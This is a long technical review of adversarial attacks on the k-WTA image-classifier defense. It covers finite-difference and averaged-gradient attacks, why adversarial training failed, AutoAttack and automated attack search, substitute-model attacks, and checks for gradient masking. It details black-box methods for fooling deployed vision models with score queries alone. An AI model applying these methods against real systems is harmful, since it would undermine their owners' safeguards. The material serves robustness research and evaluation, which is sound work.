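The attack paper is inconsistent about which estimate it used. The text proposes a black-box attack with finite differences, but the formula averages gradients, which only a white-box attacker can compute.

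Later researchers disagree about whether the attack was black-box or white-box. Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, attribute the 0.16% to NES, which uses only the model's scores. The SecML-Torch tutorial also describes the attack as querying the model to estimate the gradient by finite differences, without computing the white-box gradient. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of black-box attacks on recent defenses, instead counts it as a white-box attack with "a special averaging technique". On this reading, Tramèr and colleagues suggested a black-box attack but never tried one.

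Parts of the paper suggest that the attack used finite differences. The paper lists as a lesson from k-WTA that score-based or decision-based attacks can match or beat gradient-based ones, which would be an odd lesson to draw from a gradient-based attack. The exercise about a smooth approximation begins "Instead of performing a black-box attack", which suggests that the original attack was black-box.

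The formula also looks like a finite-difference estimate with a mistake in it. An average of gradients has no reason to divide by $\sigma$. Finite differences do, because they divide a change in the loss by a distance. In the notation of the printed formula, with $\delta_j = \sigma u_j$, the finite-difference version would be

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \left[L(x + \delta_j) - L(x - \delta_j)\right] u_j,$$

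which has the same factor in front except for the 2. (The factor has no effect on an attack that uses only signs.)

The number of copies is weaker evidence. Backpropagation computes all 3,072 entries of a gradient at once, so averaging gradients usually takes far fewer samples. Even if the part of each gradient specific to its plateau were ten times as large as the part common to all of them, an average of 1,000 gradients would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the common part. Drawing 20,000 samples would make sense only if the gradients differed much more than that between plateaus, which is possible in a k-WTA network.

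The attack therefore more likely used finite differences, but the published descriptions are not conclusive. Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all their attacks, and only the code can reliably settle the question. The answer affects who could carry out the attack, because finite differences require only the network's output scores, which an outsider could obtain with enough queries, while averaged gradients require the weights. If the attack used averaged gradients, its success would also show that the local slopes on the plateaus contain part of the larger trend.

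### Disclosure and timing

Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind all thirteen defenses and offered them code or adversarial examples so that they could check the results. Twelve of the teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not answer the first message. The paper doesn't name that team, so we can't tell from it whether Xiao and colleagues replied.

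The attack became public in February 2020, about two months before Xiao and colleagues were due to present k-WTA at the ICLR conference on 26 to 30 April. It reduced the accuracy of the main k-WTA networks for CIFAR-10 to almost zero. Tramèr and colleagues published their own paper later that year at NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference.

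## Why k-WTA weakened adversarial training

The 0.16% is the more damaging of the two results, because adversarial training normally works. Athalye and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 0.031, running gradient attacks of 100 to 10,000 steps until they converged, and the network kept 47% accuracy. (A plot in the same paper shows 50%.) *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) reports 51.37% for a ResNet-18 with ReLU at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of varied attacks that needs no tuning by hand.

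Neither network exactly matches the k-WTA one. Mądry and colleagues used a wider architecture, and Yu and colleagues trained theirs with DAJAT, a 2022 method that relies on data augmentation. Tramèr and colleagues also didn't run their averaging attack on a ReLU network, though it should gain little there because the ordinary gradient is already a decent guide. These differences couldn't plausibly account for a gap of more than 45 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that k-WTA is ineffective as a defense and also "makes adversarial training *worse*".

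Adversarial training still lowered the k-WTA network's clean accuracy, as it usually does. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the drop was about ten percentage points, slightly more than for the ReLU network. The training added almost no robustness in return.

### Training on weak examples

Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss within the budget, but it has to rely on an attack to find that worst case. Xiao and colleagues used PGD with eight steps. If $\delta_{\text{PGD}}$ is the perturbation it returns, each update changes the weights along

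$$-\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta_{\text{PGD}}, y),$$

which lowers the loss at that one point. In a ReLU network this usually helps elsewhere too. The loss is continuous, so it also falls at nearby points, and PGD reaches similar losses from different starting points, so the point it finds is probably about as bad as any other that a gradient attack would find.

On the jagged loss surface of a k-WTA network, PGD often stops at an image that the network still classifies correctly. Training on such an image changes the network very little. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the true class's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to that class. If PGD returns an image with $p = 0.95$, the loss and the slope are both about 0.05. If a better attack would have found an image with $p = 0.05$, the loss there is about 3.0 and the slope is 0.95,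 which is 19 times as large. Training uses only the first image, so the update is small even though the network is still vulnerable to the better attack.

Longer training doesn't correct this, because the jagged loss hinders the attack in every epoch. Xiao and colleagues' loss plots still showed spikes after adversarial training. Training may even favor jaggedness, since any weight change that makes PGD stop at a lower loss reduces the training loss, whether or not it removes adversarial examples. Networks trained on FGSM examples fail in a similar way, but they mislead the attack only after some training, whereas k-WTA does so from the start.

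### How well the explanation is supported

Tramèr and colleagues measured the 0.16%. Weak training examples plausibly caused it, but that is an inference. The direct test would be to train a k-WTA network on examples from an attack that averages over the jumps, and then attack it at full strength. Neither Tramèr and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues did this.

The full attack requires far too much computation to use in training. It evaluates the network two million times per image, so at 10,000 images per second, 80 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about 25 years. Averaging 20 gradients at each of the eight PGD steps would require only 20 times as much computation as the original training attack. Whether 20 are enough depends on how much the gradients differ from one plateau to the next, and averaged gradients would still leave out the jumps between plateaus.

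Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the fluctuations create adversarial examples in places where an ordinary network would be right, which may also have weakened adversarial training. If so, a better training attack would help less than expected, because the network would have to control its fluctuations around every image as well as learn a better trend.

Adversarial training also depends on the gradient for the weights. Summing over a batch of images makes the training loss smooth, as Xiao and colleagues argued, but backpropagation still computes a slope for each image that ignores the jumps in that image's loss, and adding up the slopes doesn't restore what they leave out. Ordinary training evidently works despite this, since it reached 89.3% clean accuracy, but the omission may hurt adversarial training more.

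### Thermometer encoding and the general rule

Athalye and colleagues had already seen a defense reduce the benefit of adversarial training. An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding kept only 30% accuracy against BPDA, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The network was trained on examples from seven steps of logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), the attack that Buckman and colleagues had designed for their encoding. Athalye and colleagues gave the same reason as above, that a network trained against a comparatively weak attack could not adapt to a stronger one. LS-PGA was weaker than BPDA when the encoding was used without adversarial training, leaving 50% accuracy while BPDA left 0%.

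By that measure, PGD was a better attack on k-WTA than LS-PGA was on thermometer encoding. It left the ordinarily trained k-WTA network with 13.3% accuracy, while the averaging attack left it with 0%. Yet after adversarial training, thermometer encoding kept 30% accuracy and k-WTA almost none, so the weakness of the training attack may not be the only cause. One possible reason is that PGD found its examples on k-WTA networks largely by chance. An example that depends on the exact position of a few jumps becomes useless once the weights change and the jumps move. Thermometer encoding has jumps only at the input, and the layers behind it can learn in the usual way. The comparison is rough because Xiao and colleagues measured the 13.3% with 40 steps of PGD but trained with eight.

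Combining defenses doesn't always reduce robustness. When Athalye and colleagues added PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier, the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone.

Tramèr and colleagues drew a rule from such cases: "Use a strong adaptive attack for adversarial training." Designers often report that a new defense and adversarial training do better together than either does separately, but in several of the cases Tramèr and colleagues examined, the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone. Of the thirteen defenses they examined, they list three under this rule: k-WTA; ME-Net, which rebuilds an image from a random part of its pixels; and asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains a separate detector for each class.

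Under this rule, comparing a combined defense with plain adversarial training is worthless if a weak attack inflates only the combination's accuracy. Both need to be tested with a strong attack, which for the combination will usually mean an adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues allowed that some versions of the techniques they broke might improve robustness, but such a version of k-WTA would need to be trained with an attack that works against it.

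### Smooth adversarial training

In June 2020, four months after the attack on k-WTA, Xie, Tan and colleagues proposed the opposite change in *Smooth Adversarial Training*. They reasoned that better gradients should improve adversarial training, because it uses gradients both to find the adversarial examples and to update the weights. They thought even ReLU was too rough, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

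They first changed only the gradients. The network used ReLU on every forward pass, and on some backward passes they replaced its slope with that of a smooth function, parametric softplus:

$$f(z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha z}), \qquad f'(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha z}}.$$

With their setting of $\alpha = 10$, the slope is 0.27 at $z = -0.1$, 0.5 at $z = 0$ and 0.73 at $z = 0.1$. This is the same technique as BPDA, but here the defender uses it.

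The experiments used ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. To save time, Xie and colleagues trained against a single PGD step from a random start, but they tested with 200 steps.

| Where the smooth slope replaced ReLU's | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the training attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
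| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The second row comes closest to testing the explanation for k-WTA. Only the attacker's gradient changed, and the trained network became more robust. Xie and colleagues confirmed that the better gradient made the attack stronger by testing it on an ordinarily trained network, where it lowered accuracy under one PGD step from 16.9% to 12.9%. Training with two PGD steps instead of one had a similar but smaller effect, adding 0.6 points of robustness.

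But the better attack added only 1.5 points, while better weight updates added nearly twice as much. Small gains are expected with ReLU because its gradient is only slightly flawed. k-WTA's gradients are much worse, and since the weight updates mattered more even with ReLU, they may also be a second cause of the problem in k-WTA networks.

The full method also uses a smooth function on the forward pass. Parametric softplus reached 38.7% robust accuracy, and the best function, SiLU (also called Swish), reached 42.3% with 69.7% clean accuracy. SiLU is $z$ multiplied by $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so it gives small nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To test whether this explained the gain, Xie and colleagues built a smooth function that is exactly zero for negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3%.

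They also varied the roughness directly. The activation function ELU has slope 1 above zero and slope $\alpha e^z$ below it, so it is smooth only for $\alpha = 1$. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 cut accuracy under attack from 41.1% to 33.2%. With CELU, a variant that stays smooth for every $\alpha$, accuracy fell only 0.5 points over the same range. At $\alpha = 2$, ELU's slope jumps by 1, as ReLU's does, and its accuracy was close to the ReLU network's 33.0%. This match may be a coincidence, but accuracy fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose, which is good evidence that the jump in slope caused the drop.

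Xie and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in the smooth networks. Accuracy fell from 48.7% under five PGD steps to 43.7% under ten and 42.7% under 50, then leveled off at 42.3% under 200. Doubling the perturbation budget lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and quadrupling it brought accuracy to zero. These checks all rely on gradients, but a smoother loss makes gradient attacks more reliable, so any masking would more likely have inflated the ReLU network's measured accuracy.

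Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. With ResNet-18 and AutoAttack, the smooth functions softplus and GELU beat ReLU by 2.3 and 0.7 points. SiLU and ELU did considerably worse than ReLU. They were worse even on the training images, where SiLU's error was 4.1 points higher and ELU's was 10.6 points higher. Xie and colleagues suggested that this was because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is sensitive to its settings, but left the question open.

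### Later comparisons of activation functions

Smooth activation functions helped less reliably than the ImageNet results suggested. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared activation functions on CIFAR-10 and found that SiLU gained only 0.8 points without extra unlabeled data and 1.13 points with it. The ranking of the other functions changed between the two settings, and the paper calls ReLU "a good choice" overall. It also notes that Xie and colleagues had trained against weak attacks with few steps. That may explain the difference, since the quality of each gradient matters more when the attack takes only one step.

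Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, trained networks with eleven activation functions, seven of them smooth, on three kinds of PGD examples and with two learning-rate schedules. Most of the alternatives had higher clean or robust accuracy than ReLU, but none had both. However, they compared the functions under FGSM, which is a poor basis for a ranking because Mądry and colleagues' network scored about ten points higher under FGSM than under 20 PGD steps. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between activation functions in this literature.

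*RCR-AF* is a more favorable view of smoothness from the same year. *RCR-AF* (2025) argues that smooth functions keep gradients stable during adversarial training, and introduced a family of functions with adjustable curvature. Yu and colleagues used this family in 2026 to ask how much smoothness is best. They measured it by the largest second derivative, $\max|\sigma''|$, which is how sharply the function bends at its sharpest point. For ReLU it is infinite. For the version of Swish in the family,

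$$\sigma(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-\alpha z}},$$

it is $\alpha/2$, so a larger $\alpha$ brings the function closer to ReLU.

Robust accuracy rose until $\max|\sigma''|$ reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then declined. The pattern held for three training methods, two architectures, and both CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100. The figures below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, under AutoAttack at 8/255.

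| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Mish | 0.36 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Swish with $\alpha = 14$ | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

Ordinary Swish is much smoother than ReLU but did worse, while a sharper version of Swish did best. Yu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A function that bends too gently is nearly linear, which limits what the network can represent, but one that bends too sharply makes the loss change abruptly as the weights change. Earlier work had linked such abrupt changes to poorer robustness on new images. Their loss measurements fit this explanation, but Yu and colleagues took them on networks trained normally rather than adversarially.

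Curvature can't be the only factor, since ELU bends more sharply than GELU, Mish and Swish but did worse than all three. Yu and colleagues also trained each network in the curvature sweep only once, and they tuned their own function but not the others, so the 3.4-point advantage over ReLU may be somewhat overstated. Even if it is accurate, it is small compared with what k-WTA lost. ReLU has a bend rather than the jumps found in k-WTA, and adversarial training works fairly well despite the bend.

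## Other attacks on k-WTA and the checks for gradient masking

Other researchers have attacked k-WTA networks since February 2020, usually while testing many other defenses. Most used general-purpose attacks, so their results show how much of the networks' weakness an evaluator could have found without studying k-WTA first.

### AutoAttack and an automated search

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Two of them are versions of PGD, called APGD, that shorten their steps automatically depending on how the loss develops. One version uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The other uses

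$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the true class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 9, 7 and 4 and the true class in first place, this loss is −(9 − 7)/(9 − 4) = −0.4. It stays at −0.4 if the network multiplies all its scores by 100, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would shrink to almost nothing. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square, is score-based. It makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, so it is the only one of the four that doesn't need a gradient.

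Yao and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, on 24 defended networks, including k-WTA networks with and without adversarial training. Adaptive AutoAttack assembles a separate attack for each network from a set of components. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| k-WTA network | Budget | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | Attacks the search chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
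| Ordinary training | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% | APGD |
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | APGD |
| Adversarial training, more time | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% | NES |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | Square |

At the usual budget of 8/255, a ready-made tool was enough. AutoAttack left 5.40% accuracy where Xiao and colleagues had reported 50.7%, and nobody had to understand k-WTA to run it. At half that budget, the same tool was badly wrong. It left the adversarially trained network with 64.91%, although NES, the score-based attack that estimates gradients from finite differences, could bring it down to 17.70%. Going by AutoAttack alone, k-WTA would have looked about 20 points better than plain adversarial training, which had 44.78% in the same comparison. (That network was probably smaller, since the attacks ran several times faster on it.)

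The search builds candidates from eight attacks with their settings, five loss functions, and changes to the network such as BPDA. It tries 64 combinations on 100 images and keeps the best 16. It tests those on 200 images and keeps four, then tests the four on 400 images and keeps one. It then sets aside the images on which this attack succeeds and repeats the process on the rest, until it has a sequence of three attacks. A time limit per image excludes slow candidates.

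The result for the adversarially trained network at 4/255 depended on the time limit. With one second per image for each attack, the search selected three versions of APGD, which hardly improved on AutoAttack. With 30 seconds, it selected NES. The NES attack took 38 hours on one graphics card, compared with 2.6 hours for AutoAttack, and the search took another 26 hours. The settings still allowed at most 80 steps of 4,000 samples each, less than a sixth of what the averaging attack of February 2020 used per image.

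Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defense. Yao and colleagues claim to automate only part of the process. The k-WTA results fit both positions fairly well, because the search found a strong attack by itself, but only after someone had chosen to allow it 30 seconds per image for this network.

For the test at 8/255, Yao and colleagues removed NES from the attacks their search could choose from, because they already knew it worked and wanted to see whether the search would find something else. The search chose Square three times, each time with a different loss function. The settings in their appendix allow each attack up to 8,000 queries and three repetitions, so the three together need at most 72,000 queries per image. Square uses only the network's output scores, so an outsider who can query a k-WTA network often enough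 can break it without knowing its weights. This holds whichever version of the averaging attack Tramèr and colleagues ran.

### Copying the network from its labels

An attacker who sees only the defended network's labels can still train a copy of it. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood and colleagues) tested this attack on k-WTA and eight other defenses, using Papernot and colleagues' 2016 method. The attacker trains the copy, a small ReLU network with four convolutional layers, on some or all of the training images and the labels that the defended network gives them. The attacker then changes every pixel value by 0.1 in the direction of the sign of the copy's gradient, gets labels for the new images, and trains the copy again on the enlarged set. After four rounds of training, an attacker who started with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has labels for 400,000. The attacker then makes adversarial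 examples for the copy and uses them against the defended network.

Mahmood and colleagues also ran a plain transfer attack, in which the copy learns from the original labels and the attacker never queries the target. The k-WTA network was a ResNet-56 without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when MIM makes the adversarial examples. (The paper prints the k-WTA results as differences from the undefended network.)

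| Attack | Undefended network | k-WTA network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transfer | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| Copy, 1% of the training images | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| Copy, 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| Copy, 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| Copy, 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| Copy, 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

k-WTA gave no protection against plain transfer, and it was much easier to attack through a copy than the undefended network was. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothes, the gap was smaller: 6.3% against 11.1% when the attacker had all the training images.

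Mahmood and colleagues describe k-WTA as about the same as no defense or slightly worse. They attribute the difference on CIFAR-10 to k-WTA's lower clean accuracy (87.5%, against 92.8% with no defense), which they say came from using two software libraries. But a 5.3-point difference in clean accuracy can't explain a gap of up to 26 points under attack. It may not explain any of the gap, because both networks scored over 98% under the weakest attacks, well above their clean accuracy, so the test images must have been ones the networks already classified correctly.

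It is also unclear whether k-WTA's jumps caused its poor results. An ensemble defense by Pang and colleagues has no jumps and had higher clean accuracy than the undefended network, yet it did 11 to 22 points worse than that network in the same tests when the attacker had at least a quarter of the training images. Mahmood and colleagues had no explanation for this.

The experiment weakens one argument for k-WTA. Xiao and colleagues had reasoned that no smooth function could imitate their network closely enough to help an attacker. The ReLU copy is continuous, so it cannot reproduce the network's jumps, but it learned roughly where the classes are, and that was enough for its adversarial examples to fool the k-WTA network on most images.

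Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that query the target's scores or labels directly, mainly because small amounts of randomness in a network can defeat them. That reason doesn't apply to k-WTA, which contains no randomness, so the study omitted the attacks that were most effective against it in Yao and colleagues' results.

### Two exercises for the reader

Tramèr and colleagues left as exercises the questions of whether BPDA would work on k-WTA with a differentiable approximation of the activation function and whether adversarial examples would transfer from a less sparse copy of the network. None of the later tests directly answers either question. Adaptive AutoAttack can replace layers with smooth substitutes, but Yao and colleagues report substitutes only for other defenses, such as thermometer encoding and JPEG compression.

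A candidate for the first exercise is easy to write down. (The following sketch and its numbers don't come from any of these papers.) If $\tau$ is the $k$-th largest value in the layer, a smooth version of k-WTA fades each value $y$ in around that threshold:

$$g(y) = y \cdot s\!\left(\frac{y-\tau}{T}\right), \qquad s(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $T$ sets the width of the transition. Its slope, with $\tau$ held fixed, is

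$$g'(y) = s + \frac{y}{T}\, s\,(1-s).$$

For $\gamma = 0.1$ and normally distributed values, $\tau$ is 1.28. With $T = 0.1$, a unit that narrowly loses at 1.08 gets a slope of 1.25, whereas backpropagation through the real layer gives it zero. A unit that narrowly wins at 1.48 gets 2.43 instead of 1. The extra slope gives PGD information it otherwise lacks, namely that raising a narrowly losing unit will soon add the unit's whole value to the layer's output.

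If $y$ follows a standard normal distribution, the ordinary slopes average 0.10, which is the share of winners. The jump at the threshold adds its height times the density there, 1.28 × 0.176, or about 0.22. Backpropagation through the real layer misses the jump's contribution, which is more than two thirds of the average slope.

The substitute still might not work well, partly because it ignores that each new winner replaces an old one. Slopes above 1 also multiply from layer to layer, so in a network as deep as ResNet-18 a few units near their thresholds could dominate the gradient. A larger $T$ would reduce the slopes but make the approximation less accurate, so choosing a value would take experiments, though these would need little compute.

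For the second exercise, a less sparse k-WTA network trained independently would probably not be a much better transfer source than a ReLU network. A k-WTA network with a high sparsity ratio $\gamma$ behaves much like a ReLU network, and ReLU networks were poor sources in the transfer tests of Xiao and colleagues. Two variants look more promising. An attacker who has the weights could raise $\gamma$ in a copy of the target and use that copy as the source, so that the two networks differ only in the number of winners. An attacker without the weights could train the less sparse network on labels produced by the target, which turned a weak transfer attack into a strong one for Mahmood and colleagues.

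### Which checks k-WTA passes

Researchers check for gradient masking in several ways, and k-WTA gives different answers to them.

The easiest check is to run the attack for longer. If accuracy keeps falling, the first attack was too short, and if it levels off, evaluators usually conclude that the attack has converged. On a k-WTA network, accuracy can also level off because the attack is stuck, so it helps to look at the loss during the attack, which PGD computes anyway, as well as the final accuracy. The SecML-Torch tutorial plots this loss for each of its five images. PGD takes 100 steps of 0.005, enough to cross the permitted range many times, but the loss goes up and down without much overall progress.

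Step size also matters. When Yao and colleagues let their search tune plain PGD, accuracy on the ordinarily trained k-WTA network at 4/255 fell from 25.4% to 14.7%, lower than under AutoAttack. Across the networks they tested, the tuned attacks typically used more than 60 steps of size 0.1 on the library's relative scale, instead of 40 steps of size 1/40. AutoAttack's version of PGD may be at a disadvantage here because it shortens its steps when the loss fails to improve, which on a jagged loss surface can happen for reasons unrelated to step length.

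On the adversarially trained network, tuning helped much less, from 64.7% to 62.4%. The 64.7% came from FGSM, a one-step attack that was stronger than PGD, DeepFool and C&W at the libraries' default settings. Xiao and colleagues had not tested FGSM. A one-step attack beating iterative ones is the first warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' 2018 list, but the sign is not entirely clear here, because Yao and colleagues report only the strongest attack's result and the margin may have been tiny. On the ordinarily trained network, PGD was the strongest of the four attacks.

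Yao and colleagues ran their entire search three times on 14 of the networks. The results had a standard deviation of 0.04 points for a network with plain adversarial training and 0.53 points for the adversarially trained k-WTA network. The k-WTA figure was the highest of all 14 and nearly twice that of a defense that transforms its input at random. k-WTA itself is deterministic, so the variation must come from the attack, which fits the suspicion that the attack often succeeds by chance. (The run in the main results was the weakest of the three; the strongest left 62.31%.) However, half a point is a small spread, and an evaluator would need results for other networks to notice that it is unusual.

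Raising the budget until the attack fools the network on every image is a weaker test, and k-WTA would very likely pass it. Strong random noise alone cut the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' ordinarily trained network to about half, so an attack with a budget of, say, 0.3 could succeed on many images even if its directions were poor. The test works best on a defense like thermometer encoding, where plain PGD doesn't change the image at all.

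A curve of accuracy against $\varepsilon$ is more informative, but nobody seems to have plotted one for k-WTA with a strong attack. The published results are isolated points. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 64.91% at 4/255 and 5.40% at 8/255. Yao and colleagues list the two tests as separate models, so different weights could account for part of the drop of about 60 points. If a single network lost that much accuracy when the budget doubled, any evaluator should ask which of AutoAttack's four attacks was responsible. Curves from two kinds of attack would be more useful than a single curve, because the APGD and NES results at 4/255 are already 46 points apart on the same network.

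Plots of the loss surface revealed the problem, but Xiao and colleagues, who published them, saw the spikes as a good sign. Such plots also show only two directions out of 3,072, and their appearance depends on the spacing of the points, since the spikes turn into plateaus at a fine enough scale.

k-WTA passed the best-known check, the comparison of black-box with white-box attacks, at least in the form in which Xiao and colleagues ran it. Their transfer attacks were all clearly weaker than white-box MIM. With score-based attacks the network fails the same check by a wide margin, as the results for NES and Square show. The outcome depends on the black-box attack, and even among transfer attacks, a copy trained on the target's labels did far better than one trained on the original labels.

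A transfer attack can therefore reveal gradient masking but can't rule it out. If it beats PGD, the gradients must be misleading, because a white-box attacker could have found the same adversarial examples. If it is weaker than PGD, the gradients may be fine, or the two networks may have different adversarial examples, as Xiao and colleagues suggested for k-WTA and ReLU.

### The checks in papers from 2025 and 2026

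The zero gradients in *Busting the Paper Ballot* were directly visible, but other recent papers still check for gradient masking by comparing white-box attacks with various black-box attacks.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested whether an older class of models is naturally more robust than neural networks. A kernel machine classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples,

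$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x, x_i),$$

where $K$ measures similarity and the weights $\alpha_i$ come from training. They report that kernel machines kept up to 40 percentage points more accuracy under attack than ordinarily trained networks on tasks with more than two classes. A gap like that in models without adversarial training would usually suggest masking, so they checked for it.

Their main attack is APGD. They also use SPSA, a score-based black-box attack that works much like NES. If SPSA does poorly, that is better evidence against gradient masking than a weak transfer attack, because score-based attacks broke k-WTA. The strength of that evidence still depends on the number of queries and the size of the nudges used to estimate the gradient. For example, NES limited to one second per image would not have exposed k-WTA at 4/255.

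k-WTA is not a close precedent for these models anyway. The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels in the study are continuous, so a finite sum of them cannot jump. A very narrow kernel could make the gradients too small to use, which is a different kind of masking.

Yadav and colleagues also varied the budget, and for 388 images of clothes they estimated the distance to the nearest class boundary by bisection, running AutoAttack at one budget after another and halving the interval each time. Bisection assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget will also succeed at every larger one. This is reasonable for a continuous model with useful gradients, but on a k-WTA network, where success depends partly on luck, bisection could return almost any distance.

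*Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) relies more directly on weak transfer. Kang and Baek attacked four object detectors built from spiking neural networks. An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and names them. A unit in a spiking network adds up its input over several time steps, sends out a spike when the total passes a threshold, and then resets. Its output jumps, as k-WTA's does, and the derivative of the spike is zero almost everywhere, so training uses a smooth substitute for the derivative, as BPDA does. This makes gradient masking a real possibility.

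Under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, the accuracy score of one detector, EMS-YOLO, fell from 0.528 to 0.042 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but it still drew 71% as many boxes as before, nearly all of them wrong. A comparable ordinary detector lost 99.6% of its boxes. Kang and Baek measured this effect by subtracting the percentage loss of boxes from the percentage loss of accuracy, which gave 92.0 − 29.0 = 63.0 for EMS-YOLO.

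The effect shrank under stronger attacks. The difference was 5.6 after 100 steps of PGD and 0.4 after 100 steps of APGD. APGD also reduced accuracy slightly less than the ten-step attack did, by 89.4% compared with 92.0%. Kang and Baek acknowledge that this resembles masking, since a stronger attack appears to achieve less. They give three reasons to believe the gradients are informative: transfer attacks had no effect, an attack on the units' internal totals worked only on EMS-YOLO, and PGD removed more boxes the longer it ran.

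k-WTA counts heavily against the first reason. Its transfer attacks were weak too, and its gradients were still a poor guide. One counterexample can't show how often the inference fails, but it involves a network with the same basic feature, an activation function that jumps. The second reason is better, since an attack that works through the gradient shows that the gradient contains something useful. It doesn't show that the gradient contains enough for PGD to come near the worst case.

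The third reason is the strongest, and here EMS-YOLO differs from k-WTA. Kang and Baek's attack is designed to lower the sum of the detector's confidence scores, which makes boxes disappear. More steps removed more boxes, so the attack was making progress on its objective. On k-WTA, 400 steps of PGD did not reliably improve the loss. The slightly smaller drop in accuracy under APGD is also only a weak sign of gradient masking, because neither attack was designed to minimize accuracy.

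If the attack is still making progress after ten steps, the ten-step result comes from an unfinished attack. Kang and Baek say the unusual failure persists with up to 100 steps, and conclude that ten steps were enough. But by 100 steps the difference had shrunk from 63.0 to 5.6. They describe a difference of 5.5 in another of their detectors, SpikeYOLO, after ten steps as a small asymmetry during ordinary loss of boxes. The gradients may well be informative, but the unusual failure may still depend largely on stopping the attack early.

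Transfer results can't decide between these readings. A more useful experiment would run an attack with gradients estimated from finite differences, using steps large enough to push many units across their thresholds, and compare the number of remaining boxes with the number left by PGD. Score-based attacks of this kind distinguished between the two explanations for k-WTA, and Yao and colleagues' results suggest giving them far more time per image than a standard test allows.

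## Later defenses built on competing or sparse activations

Since an attack broke k-WTA, researchers have proposed other ways of choosing winners, and some report high accuracy under strong attacks. This could be because perturbations have less effect on a network with few active units, or only because the choice of winners makes the network's gradient hard to use in an attack.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation on k-WTA in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, using a search that needs no gradient. They tried a regular grid of points along one to six directions around an image, up to an $L_2$ distance of 0.5, and ran PGD in the same small region. On an undefended network, PGD with 20 restarts succeeded on every image for which any method found an adversarial example. On the k-WTA network, it succeeded on only 91%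 of such images, and a single run succeeded on 63%. With six directions, the grid succeeded on all of them and PGD with 20 restarts succeeded on 83%.

Lucas and colleagues concluded that k-WTA makes adversarial examples harder to find but not rarer. These numbers clearly show that they are harder to find. They don't establish that they are no rarer, because each percentage is a share of the vulnerable images in that network, and the number of vulnerable images could differ between networks. The attack of February 2020 is better evidence for that claim, because it reduced accuracy to almost zero at the usual budget.

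### Drawing the winner at random

In the local winner-take-all (LWTA) units of the 2019 comparison, the strongest unit in each small block always wins. Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, drew the winner at random instead. If the units in a block have values $h_1, \dots, h_U$, unit $u$ wins with probability

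$$p_u = \frac{e^{h_u}}{\sum_v e^{h_v}}.$$

The winner passes on its value and the others output zero. If two units have values of 2 and 1, the first wins 73% of the time. A convolutional layer draws winners separately at each position in the image, so classifying the same image twice activates different units.

A random draw has no useful derivative, so during training Panousis and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation that gives each unit a fractional weight instead of choosing one winner. They also added a penalty that pulls the probabilities towards an equal split, and trained the networks on PGD examples. At test time they used one draw per prediction. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a Wide ResNet at three widths, with ReLU figures from an earlier study that used the same adversarial training.

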